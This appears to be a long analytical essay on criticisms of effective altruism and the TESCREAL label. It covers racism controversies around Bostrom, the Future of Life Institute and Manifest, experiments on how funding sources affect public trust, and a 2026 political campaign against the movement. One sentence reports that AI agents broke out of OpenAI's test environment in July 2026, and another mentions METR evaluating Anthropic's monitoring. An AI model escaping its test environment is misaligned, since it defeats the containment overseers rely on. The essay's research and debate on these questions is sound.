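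Torres has since focused more on the future that they think both sides want. The introduction to ZNetwork's interview with Torres, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, describes a Silicon Valley vision in which digital beings replace biological humans. Torres calls this a preference for human extinction. This charge is more precise than the acronym because a particular person can be asked whether they hold that preference. A donor who hopes that machines will succeed humanity should answer differently from one who funds AI safety so that her grandchildren can live long lives.

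### Three hard cases

A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets because GiveWell recommends them is an effective altruist, so the acronym includes her, but she may have no opinion about AGI and no wish to live for ever. Gebru's concession about the "REAL" letters applies to her. Cremer's account suggests that some of the movement's staff would have given her a low score. "Effective altruist who gives to global health" describes her much more accurately than "TESCREAL" does.

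Geoffrey Hinton presents the opposite problem. He fears that AI could destroy humanity, but he spent his career in academic research and at Google, outside these communities. If the label excludes him, it does not explain fear of AI. If it includes him because he shares some of Bostrom's concerns, it covers anyone persuaded by Bostrom's arguments. It might then include Torres too, who Brennan notes supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

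The TESCREAL label better explains the funding choices of Jaan Tallinn, who invests in Anthropic and also funds groups that want to halt its work. Gebru and Torres would not be surprised that someone who fears AGI also helped a company to build it. But they could also have explained a donor who only invested, by calling him an accelerationist, or one who only funded protests, by calling him a doomer. Tallinn's own reasons explain the combination more exactly. He thinks other investors would have replaced him, and that he will have more to give to safety work if AI advances quickly.

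One way to judge a label is by how well it predicts what people support. Suppose that 90% of doomers and 10% of accelerationists, in equal-sized groups, favour a halt to AGI. The Brier score measures the average squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. A forecaster who knows each person's group can forecast 90% or 10% and will score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average. If the forecaster knows only that they are all TESCREAL, the best forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25, the same as when forecasting a coin toss.

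The label may still help predict other views, since people who hold one of these beliefs are probably more likely than average to hold several, to expect AI to change the world soon and to take uploaded minds seriously. Researchers could test this by asking a large sample how far they agree with each of the seven ideologies separately. If the combined score predicted anything that the separate answers did not, such as indifference to biased AI systems, Gebru and Torres would have evidence that the ideologies form a real bundle. So far they have relied mainly on texts and biographies, which are better evidence for a history of ideas than for a claim about what most members think.

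*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* offers a rival label for the technological politics that worries Gebru and Torres. It uses "up wing" for people who see radical technology as a way out of the conflict between left and right, and finds them influential in large technology companies and the US government. Andreessen clearly fits this category. Using it does not imply that the nurse shares his politics, and it would exclude someone campaigning for a permanent halt.

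### Effective altruism as a justification for wealth

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) criticizes effective altruism from the left on different grounds. The article appeared in The New Republic in October, during the Trump administration's feud with the movement. Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the wealth and power they wanted. A billionaire can feel entitled to a fortune if he plans to spend it on saving the world. Gyauch-Lewis accepts that some adherents are sincere.

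Gebru and Torres explain the movement by its intellectual origins, while Gyauch-Lewis explains it by its usefulness to rich people. Gyauch-Lewis's argument needs fewer premises. It would hold even if effective altruism came entirely from Singer and had no connection with transhumanism, and it applies equally to a billionaire who funds only malaria nets. Torres now uses both arguments. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars.

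The behaviour of rich donors gives this argument mixed support. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be an expensive way to justify a fortune. Andreessen's philosophy doesn't require him to give money away, since he can claim to save lives just by investing in AI. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and they can keep control of the company, and with it much of their power, after giving away most of their shares.

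Scharpf, an economist who has spent two decades building social enterprises, makes a similar charge of "moral laundering" in Fortune. Her main examples are Bankman-Fried, who she says used the movement to justify a fraudulent business, and Anthropic, which warned investors at length that its technology could be catastrophic while selling them shares. Bankman-Fried is the stronger example, because he promoted his future giving while taking customers' money. Anthropic's warnings are weaker evidence, since securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks.

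The TESCREAL argument and Gyauch-Lewis's both explain why people might hold a belief, but they don't address whether it is true. Even if every donor had taken up AI safety to feel better about being rich, AI agents would still have broken out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. This seriously limits Gebru and Torres's argument, because they use the movement's history to cast doubt on its warnings. It matters less for Gyauch-Lewis, whose complaint about concentrated wealth could be right even if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks.

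The philosopher Alice Crary made a more testable version of the complaint in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). She argued that the movement's money had given its charity evaluators the power to elevate the animal advocacy groups they considered effective, while other groups lost standing and some of their funding. Researchers could check this against grant records without guessing at donors' motives. The equivalent test for AI would be whether groups that study bias and labour conditions lost money or staff as safety funding grew.

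## Racism and far-right controversies, and how funders responded

Gebru and Torres base their evidence of racism in these communities partly on old messages from the Extropians' mailing list. The best known, by Nick Bostrom, became public in January 2023. That month a Swedish magazine reported that the Future of Life Institute had offered money to a far-right outlet's foundation, and in June 2024 a festival in Berkeley drew criticism for its choice of speakers. Nobody has shown that a donor knowingly paid for racist work in any of these cases. After the festival controversy, however, the field's largest donor said he no longer wanted to pay for platforms used by people he loathed.

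Exclusionary politics here means support for ranking people's worth or rights by race, ancestry or ability. Holding such a view, inviting someone who holds it to speak, and funding that person are three different things. An organiser may reject a guest's opinions, and a donor who helps buy a building may not know who will speak there.

### Bostrom's email

In 1996, as a student in London, Bostrom wrote to the mailing list about offensive styles of communication. He gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example of a sentence he liked and thought was true. He explained that he meant a difference in average IQ, denied disliking Black people, and used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear him. Bostrom published the message himself after hearing that someone was searching the archive, and The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’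 N-Word Mass Email* then reported on it.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and wrote that he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He also said it did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the email that he thought the sentence was true. He took no position on whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability and left the question to experts. He rejected eugenics as people commonly understand it, but favoured wide choice for parents who use genetic screening.

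The Daily Beast pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for the claim about IQ, and much of the argument among effective altruists was about that omission. His critics said that people had used the same claim to justify forced sterilisation, and that someone who writes about humanity's future should show that he knows this. They also argued that culture and environment affect test scores and that international IQ data are poor. A Nigerian effective altruist living in Britain thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold more acceptable views. Another member answered that the harm to Black effective altruists and to the movement's work mattered more than Bostrom's candour.

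In a one-paragraph statement, the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible" and described the equal worth of all people as the movement's core belief. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected that this was not a core belief of effective altruism. He thought that people are in practice worth roughly the same, because human minds differ so little, but he saw no core principle of the movement that would stop someone from giving more or less weight to people whose minds were substantially different.

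This disagreement matters beyond the wording of a press statement because Habryka's version makes equality depend on a factual claim about human minds, and racists have long disputed such claims. Other commenters gave a stronger defence of equality, arguing that an equal improvement in wellbeing matters equally whoever receives it. On that view, a person's intelligence has no bearing on how much their pain counts. A leader of the centre later apologised for posting a text written for journalists and said it was not meant to imply that Bostrom rejected equality.

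Oxford condemned the email and opened an investigation. The investigation concluded in August 2023 that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, according to the passage of its findings that he has published.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024, but the email was probably not the main reason. According to the institute, its faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email came out. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* includes a complaint about how much work it took to receive a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. But the faculty didn't decide against renewing the remaining staff's contracts until late 2023, so the affair may have contributed at the end.

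By July 2022 the institute had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from SFF, according to the EA Forum's entry *Future of Humanity Institute*. The freeze left these funders with few new grants to withhold when the email appeared, so the case is a poor test of how they respond to racism.

### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

The Future of Life Institute came much closer to funding exclusionary politics. In August 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, signed a letter promising $100,000 to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation once it had registered in Sweden. The foundation's board consisted of senior editors of Nya Dagbladet, a small online newspaper. The Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo found the letter in public records and revealed the offer.

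Nya Dagbladet clearly meets the definition of exclusionary politics. Its editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, accused Jews of making false allegations of mass murder in a 2020 editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day. In 2022 another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. The newspaper also promoted "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

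The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) blames poor vetting. Staff had classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and it was one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. The institute normally tells applicants that it intends to fund them before it finishes its checks, and sends a binding contract only afterwards. By its account, the checks turned up the newspaper's support for ethnopluralism, and the institute rejected the proposal in November 2022. Expo first asked about the grant on 15 December. If the November date is right, the institute changed its mind without pressure from journalists, but the institute is the only source for that date in the published reports.

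Tegmark's first answer to Expo was misleading. He wrote that the institute had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia", although he had told the foundation in a letter that the institute had approved one. The institute had not, however, paid any money. Tegmark stopped replying once Expo showed him the letter. The institute later explained that his mother had died on the day the magazine first wrote to him.

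Tegmark's first public response, on the EA Forum, was combative. He complained about a headline that mentioned Elon Musk, a donor to the institute, and pointed out that the Swedish state had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. On 16 January 2023 he added a paragraph calling Nazi groups despicable and regretting that the institute had not understood the newspaper sooner.

The comparison with the Swedish state is partly fair, since the press authority presumably knew the country's newspapers better than an American charity did. But the same authority had refused Nya Dagbladet's application a year earlier. When effective altruists discussed the Future of Life Institute's offer on the EA Forum, one skimmed the newspaper's front page and thought it looked like a milder Breitbart, the right-wing American site. Another found its section on the Holocaust and linked to an editorial denying the accepted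 death toll. A grantmaker who looked only at the front page could have missed the extremism, but a few minutes of searching would have revealed it.

The person who started that discussion was angry at first, but later retracted several statements after concluding that ignorance was the right explanation. Others were less satisfied because the institute never admitted that its letter went beyond "initially positive" interest.

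Suspicion also grew because Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, and Tegmark had appeared on Shapiro's podcast. Tegmark told VICE World News that the newspaper had never paid his brother and that the grant would not have funded him. He also said he was shocked by the revelations and would have nothing more to do with the newspaper. The family tie may explain why the proposal seemed trustworthy, but nobody has produced evidence that Shapiro arranged it.

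No money followed the offer, but Andersson cited it to Swedish officials who doubted that his foundation had enough money to operate. They declined to count funds it had not yet received. The Future of Life Institute has since promised to ask earlier for more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history. It could also list any remaining checks in its letters, so that applicants cannot present a provisional decision as final.

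### Manifest 2024

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In June 2024 it took place at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. A week later the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston about guests with links to eugenics or racism, and about FTX's attempt to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024), one guest was Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote a paper defending eugenics. This alone does not show that he thinks some people deserve more rights than others, because bioethicists sometimes use "eugenics" to mean genetic screening that parents choose freely. The most controversial speaker was the political writer Richard Hanania. He had admitted that posts from his early twenties encouraged racism and misogyny, and said he no longer held such views.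 Some effective altruists did not believe him, citing his later comments about race and crime.

A pseudonymous attendee wrote the most detailed criticism from inside the community, *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024). The attendee counted eight people associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a euphemism for claims about innate racial differences, among the special guests at Manifest and LessOnline, a rationalist event held shortly before Manifest. The attendee wrote that some participants tested strangers' views on race with coded remarks, such as saying they were interested in "demographics". The attendee does not seem hostile, having found people extremely friendly, enjoyed the events and said they would probably go again, but no one can check an anonymous person's count.

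Quillette (2024) called the Guardian's report shabby and described a programme that included a mathematics lecture, a debate about AI safety and a night market. Several effective altruists complained about factual errors in the report, and the Guardian corrected at least one. But the organisers did not dispute that they had invited controversial speakers. Austin Chen of Manifund had chosen most of the special guests and took responsibility for them. He wrote that he did not endorse all their opinions, that he found some of Hanania's posts distasteful, and that he wanted people who disagreed to meet. He and his colleagues had worried months earlier about inviting too many controversial people and tried to balance them with guests known for their warmth.

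Dustin Moskovitz's response had the largest consequences. He wrote in comments on the EA Forum that he did not want to see someone he loathed on a platform "only to discover I paid for the platform". He blamed rationalists for making room for such people through "decoupling norms", the habit of judging a claim separately from its history and the person making it. He wrote that he could not set the community's norms but could decide whether to fund them.

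Moskovitz did not name Manifest or Hanania in those comments. Objections to racism were probably only one cause of Good Ventures' withdrawal that summer. The withdrawal included subjects unrelated to race and affected less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking. Moskovitz later gave to Lightcone Commons, so the break with Lightcone was not complete.

Moskovitz was also only indirectly connected to the decision that people objected to. Good Ventures' money had helped to support Lightcone, which provided the venue, and the festival's organisers chose the speakers. A donor in that position can attach conditions to a grant or stop giving, and Moskovitz stopped giving. When Habryka and others told him that this had made people afraid to speak freely, he agreed that it had, wrote that this was not his aim, and offered to try to reduce the effect.

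### Open debate and the people who stay away

Supporters of Manifest's guest list argue that a community devoted to clear thinking has to hear from people with ugly opinions, because some of their other ideas may be right. One defender of Hanania pointed out that he promotes prediction markets and criticises factory farming to a mostly right-wing audience that few effective altruists could reach. Reputations can also be unfair. A professional forecaster who objected to Hanania accused him of thinking that gender-neutral pronouns were worse than genocide, then admitted to misunderstanding the essay he had cited.

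The same forecaster gave the main argument on the other side. He ran an AI think tank, used forecasts in his work and would normally have been keen to attend, but he stayed away because of guests like Hanania. Attendees rated their willingness to recommend the event at 9.0 out of 10 on the organisers' feedback form, but he could not be counted in that score because only people who came could fill in the form.

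Such absences can change an event even if the organisers never invite another extremist. Suppose 500 people attend and 50 of them come mainly to talk about race. If 100 of the others stay home the next year, the share who come for that reason rises from 10% to 12.5%, which may persuade more people to stay away. Chen had this effect in mind when he looked for warmer guests.

In the comments on *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, Ben Millwood proposed separating exclusionary beliefs from merely controversial ones. His example of the latter was beliefs about nuclear power, which people argue about fiercely even though nobody's right to participate depends on the answer. Another commenter, River, replied that the distinction was incoherent because any opinion, including one about nuclear power, will put somebody off.

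Another commenter tested River's claim with an imaginary speaker, Alice, who believes everyone called Bob is a secret alien she should attack. River agreed organisers could ban her, but only because she might commit a crime. Jeff Kaufman then suggested a harder version, in which Alice thinks Bobs have no moral standing, but she can be trusted to obey the law and treat them politely.

The real disagreement is clearest in Kaufman's version, where Bob is physically safe but must spend the weekend near someone who thinks his interests don't count. He can't escape this by changing his own views. A supporter of nuclear power faces nothing comparable. Millwood's distinction therefore holds, though it doesn't settle every decision about whom to invite. It gives organisers a strong reason to exclude someone who still ranks people's rights by race, and a weaker one to exclude someone who has credibly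 given up that view or who defends parents' use of genetic screening.

### A pattern or exceptions

Surveys suggest that most members of these communities are not on the right. In a 2022 survey of about 3,500 effective altruists by Rethink Priorities, a research group, about three-quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left and fewer than one in twenty on the right. Roughly two-thirds were men and three-quarters were white. The figures for rationalists are older and come from LessWrong's 2014 survey of about 1,500 people. Most were liberals, social democrats or libertarians, and only a few per cent were conservatives. More than four-fifths were men, and a similar share were white.

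The respondents are volunteers, so the surveys over-represent people who follow the forums and like the community enough to answer a long questionnaire, and they miss anyone who left because of racism. Asking respondents whether they are on the left or right also reveals little about their views on race, since a person can vote for left-wing parties and still believe in innate racial differences in intelligence. The surveys are good evidence that these are not far-right movements, but they cannot show how many members hold exclusionary views.

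Manifest's guest list is also a poor sample of members' opinions. If 2% of the people the organisers might have invited were associated with eugenics or human biodiversity, a random selection of 57 speakers, the number on the festival's website, would include about one of them. Four would be unusual, and eight would turn up less than once in 10,000 selections. If the attendee's count is roughly right, the organisers' taste explains the list much better than chance does. Critics can fairly blame the organisers for that choice, but the list doesn't show that one member in seven agrees with those speakers.

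The three cases can be seen as part of a pattern, because arguments about race and intelligence keep returning in the same circles, from the Extropians' list to Lighthaven, and respected members often defend the people involved. They could also be exceptions, since their causes differed. Bostrom wrote his email decades before it became a scandal, the Future of Life Institute failed to check an applicant and then rejected it, and Manifest's organisers knew whom they were inviting. Effective altruists were among the critics in each case.

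The evidence supports a narrower pattern than critics usually allege. Parts of the rationalist community have been unusually willing to give a platform to people associated with racist ideas, and this has driven away some members and at least one major donor. There is much less evidence of a similar pattern in funding. Only one of the three cases, the Nya Dagbladet offer, involved a funder choosing an openly exclusionary organisation, and the institute withdrew the offer before paying.

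Better data could change that judgement. To study who is given a platform, researchers could list the speakers at every large rationalist and effective-altruist event over several years, hide the names of the events, and have independent readers rate each speaker's published views against one definition. They would also need to do this for technology and forecasting conferences outside the network. If the rationalist and effective-altruist events consistently had a higher share of speakers who met the definition, Manifest would look like part of a pattern.

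Auditors could check a random sample of grants for recipients that promoted exclusionary politics. If they examined 300 grants and found none, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all grants went to such recipients. SFF and Manifund publish enough for outsiders to begin this audit now. Coefficient Giving would have to supply the grants missing from its public lists.

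## How a funding source affects public trust

Warranted trust is the trust a source deserves on the evidence, but people may trust a source more or less than that. For example, they may believe a one-sided report without asking who paid for it, or reject a correct calculation because a billionaire paid for it. Experiments can measure how far a funder's name changes people's trust, but most cannot show whether the change was justified.

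### When the funder is evidence

A funding source affects public trust most when people cannot check a claim themselves. In October 2026, for example, METR judged Anthropic's monitoring partly on examples missing from the company's public report. Outsiders cannot inspect those examples, so they have good reason to ask who pays METR and who controls its access.

The funder matters much less when people can check a claim for themselves. Anyone can read New York's RAISE Act to see which AI companies it covers, and the answer does not depend on who supported the bill. The same is true of a mathematical proof or an average calculated from a published dataset. A prediction that the act will prevent accidents relies on judgment, so the forecaster's funding matters more.

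Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives a way to work out how much to discount a warning:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An expert picked at random would warn about the system 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% if it were safe, so that expert's warning raises the reader's estimate to 50%. Suppose instead that a donor picked an expert who was already worried, and who would warn 95% of the time if the system were dangerous and 70% if it were safe. Her warning raises the estimate only to about 25%. If she publishes a test that other people can repeat, the reader can rely on the test instead of her opinion.

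Published work involves choices that readers cannot see. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) argues that these choices justify doubting even drug-company trials that look rigorous.

The link between funding and results depends on how much freedom the researchers have. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical reviews from 1998 to 2023. Among observational studies, in which researchers do not control who gets a treatment, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher when industry sponsored the study. The difference was much smaller among randomised trials, probably because their rules leave researchers fewer choices. By the same reasoning, an AI safety test with rules fixed in advance deserves more trust than an open-ended search for bad behaviour, whoever pays for it.

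### What doctors do with disclosures

The best-known experiment on funding disclosure is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). Of the 503 American internists approached, 269 took part, according to NEJM Clinician. Each doctor read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the trials and whether each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or named no funder. In the company version, the lead author also had a financial tie to the company.

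The doctors recognised the better trials and trusted them more. But they also reacted to the funder, whatever the quality of the trial. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial.

Kesselheim's team found this worrying. They thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* partly defends the doctors. If companies are more likely than other funders to withhold data or hide bad results, it is rational to trust their trials less. But examples of bad company trials do not show how much less to trust them, and government-funded researchers may have conflicts of their own.

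Two later experiments found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, based on 75 real trials that drug companies had funded. Naming the company raised the doctors' confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the authors' financial ties lowered confidence by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure (95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4). The experiment was big enough to detect only a large effect, so a modest loss of trust remains possible.

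Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, ran a similar test in which 395 Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of a summary about an imaginary drug for psychosis. Ratings averaged 4.64 out of 10 with a company's name on the summary and 4.76 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed, averaging 8.0 out of 10, that drug companies can influence results, a belief they apparently did not apply to the summary.

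The results probably conflict in part because the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment knew it was about funding, according to NEJM, while the French and Dutch doctors did not. Each of Kesselheim's doctors also saw several kinds of funder and could compare them. A line of small print about funding may therefore have little effect by itself, but much more once somebody tells readers to look at it.

### The public, nonprofits and think tanks

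Ordinary readers react strongly when someone points out a conflict of interest. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed people unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by an attack. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of cancer. Depending on the version, participants learned that the study had no control group, that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for eight years, or that his colleagues thought he was sloppy.

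On a six-point scale, alleging a conflict of interest lowered support for a scientist's claim by 0.59 points among 439 college students and by 0.83 among 199 other American adults. Alleging a flaw in the scientist's research lowered it by 0.63 and 0.57 points, and the differences between the two attacks were not statistically significant. Calling the scientist sloppy had no clear effect. An opponent can therefore do about as much damage by pointing out who pays a scientist as by finding a serious mistake, and it usually takes less work.

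Barrios and colleagues compared several kinds of conflict of interest. They asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed a research finding, then told them about a conflict and asked again. Trust fell by 28% on average. The last column of the table lists what may be the closest equivalent in AI safety.

| What readers learned | Change in trust | Closest case in AI safety |
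|---|---|---|
| The author had a financial conflict | −27% | A company pays the evaluator of its models |
| The author's politics fitted the result | −17% | A researcher who already fears AI reports a danger |
| The data were private | −20% | An evaluator relies on a company's unpublished records |
| The owner of the data could review the paper | −52% | A company can review an evaluator's report before it appears |
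| The owner of the data gave up that right | +12% | A company shares its records with no right of review |
| The data were public | +4% | A team publishes its tests in full |

The amount of money made little difference. An author with a $10,000 consulting fee lost 37% of readers' trust, and one with $1 million lost 44%. If groups such as METR receive money from Anthropic's shareholders, the public may react almost as strongly to a small share of such funding as to a large one.

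In one case, Barrios and colleagues could compare how much readers reduced their trust with the reduction calculated from their statistical model. Earlier research had found that central-bank staff report larger benefits from their banks' bond-buying programmes than outside researchers do. For that kind of conflict of interest, the two reductions were about the same.

People generally view nonprofits more favourably than companies. Besley, McCright and colleagues asked 526 American adults about a proposed study of trans fats (*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, 2017). The study's partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. On a seven-point scale, including Kellogg's lowered the study's perceived fairness by 0.92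 points, and including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, the changes were −0.73 and +0.27. However, these organisations were research partners, and people may react differently to donors.

A nonprofit can lose some of this advantage if its money comes from a company with a stake in the results. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reports a survey with 1,337 usable responses. On average, participants rated their trust in Cancer Research UK, a charity, at 5.79 out of 7 and in the tobacco company Philip Morris International at 4.66. They gave the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World 5.04 before learning that Philip Morris funded it. Once they knew, they had less trust in its scientists' honesty, in its results and in how it would use those results, but they thought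 its scientists were just as competent as before.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nearest equivalent in AI, since its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies' long record of deceiving the public about science probably made the reaction stronger.

Think tanks start with less trust, mainly because many people have no opinion of them. Transparify's *Citizens Demand Think Tank Transparency, Too* describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which only a fifth trusted think tanks and 56% did not know whether to. For an organisation such as RAND, officials' trust matters more than the public's. The political scientist Carey Doberstein found in a randomised experiment that civil servants in British Columbia were more likely to trust a report from academics than one from a nonprofit, according to a Science 2.0 commentary hostile to campaign groups.

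These experiments suggest that the public treats philanthropic money like industry money only when a company is behind it. None tested the most relevant case, a philanthropist who gains nothing financially but strongly believes that AI is dangerous. The smaller loss of trust for political conflicts in the table suggests that such a donor's grantees would lose some trust, but less than people on a company's payroll.

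No published experiment appears to have varied who paid for a warning about AI. The closest work is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports polls of 89 people at a Harvard lecture event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The audience was already unusually worried, there was no comparison group, and everyone attended the same event, so the results can't show the effect of funding.

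Researchers could cheaply run a proper experiment on how funding affects trust by showing people the same warning with one of four descriptions of its funding: an AI company, a philanthropist who fears AI, a government science agency, or no funder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in total.

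### FTX and borrowed reputation

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was the most damaging funding scandal in effective altruism's history. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had made large grants that year, including $17.9 million to Longview. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Grantees risked losing money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some gifts the company made before its collapse to repay creditors. FTX's estate tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone. A charity that has already spent such a grant on salaries or a building must find the money elsewhere, even if it did not know the donor was dishonest.

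The movement's reputation suffered too. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, describes steady growth until 2022 and serious damage afterwards. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement was now "on an up", citing attendance at its New York conference in October 2026. But attendance shows how existing supporters feel. Measuring the movement's reputation among everyone else would require polls that asked the same questions before and after the scandal.

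Bankman-Fried's fraud is good evidence that his promises, which customers and charities could not check, were unreliable. It also raises fair doubts about the judgment of people who vouched for him. But it is very poor evidence about AI, because other researchers can still repeat any experiment the Future Fund paid for.

Opponents of AI-risk advocacy still cite the Bankman-Fried case. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, used it in a September 2026 essay as an example of how the movement's language can hide self-interest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Attempted Coup*. The case is a reasonable warning about donors who ask for trust because they plan to give their money away, but it does not show that the people now warning about AI are lying.

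### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas to seek information about who funded its nonprofit critics, NBC News reported.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. He was suing the company and owned a competitor, and he had given money to the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in NBC's story. If he had paid a group to criticise OpenAI, the public would have had good reason to discount any claims that rested only on the word of the group's staff.

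OpenAI's subpoenas were much harder to justify for groups with no apparent link to Musk. A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena needs a lawyer even if it has nothing to hide, and donors who value their privacy may give elsewhere. Either effect could silence critics, even if OpenAI didn't intend it. Voluntary disclosure is cheaper. SFF, for example, publishes most of its grants, so anyone can look up its recommendation for Encode without going to court. But even a complete list of donors would not have addressed the nonprofits' criticisms of OpenAI.

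### The campaign against effective altruism

The Trump administration's attack on effective altruism in September 2026 repeated charges that were at least a year old. David Sacks had complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2025. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a former Defense Department official who accused RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, of placing people who shared his views on AI in government. In a 2017 speech, Matheny had urged effective altruists to take government jobs, including junior ones. RAND replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and that the organisation did not approach AI mainly as an existential threat.

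The campaign grew after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks again argued that groups tied to effective altruism were seeking rules that would make the United States less competitive. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

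Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump predicted that people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for others who did not have the country's interests at heart. He did not say who those others were. Sankar went further and compared the concern with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards' *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

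The White House memo on "the Anthropic knot" appeared the following week. Curi and Caputo report that it accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. It also mentioned abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, without tying any of them directly to Amodei. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company shared one of the administration's complaints, telling Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

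Anthropic's side of the story came from earlier statements. Amodei had said in interviews that he was not a member of the movement, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, had said it was "not a theme of the organization". These statements are about identifying with the movement and do not address the family and professional ties that the memo described, some of which are real.

Robinson blamed part of the hostility on misunderstanding. He told AFP that effective altruists' ideas were strange enough for people to misread, and that the attention was a chance for his centre to explain them better. He also said that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI had. Coefficient Giving's plans also put more money into global health than into AI.

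Peter Singer defended effective altruism's record in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, citing GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. He also asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effective giving. His defense is a good answer to the claim that the movement does nothing useful, but it doesn't address whether the movement's donors exaggerate the danger of AI.

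The campaign also had little to do with whether companies can control their AI agents. Effective altruists do care about foreigners and animals, and some of their donors do want stricter AI rules, but neither fact is evidence on that question. The critics have financial interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Sankar's company sells AI software to the US military. Experiments by Barnes and colleagues suggest that such attacks on motive could work anyway.

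### Polls before and after

After the attack began, many Americans still wanted to slow AI down. Mowshowitz reproduces late-September figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought AI was very or somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action even after hearing about competition from China, one of the administration's main arguments against regulation. In another poll, nearly 80% supported slowing or stopping AI development.

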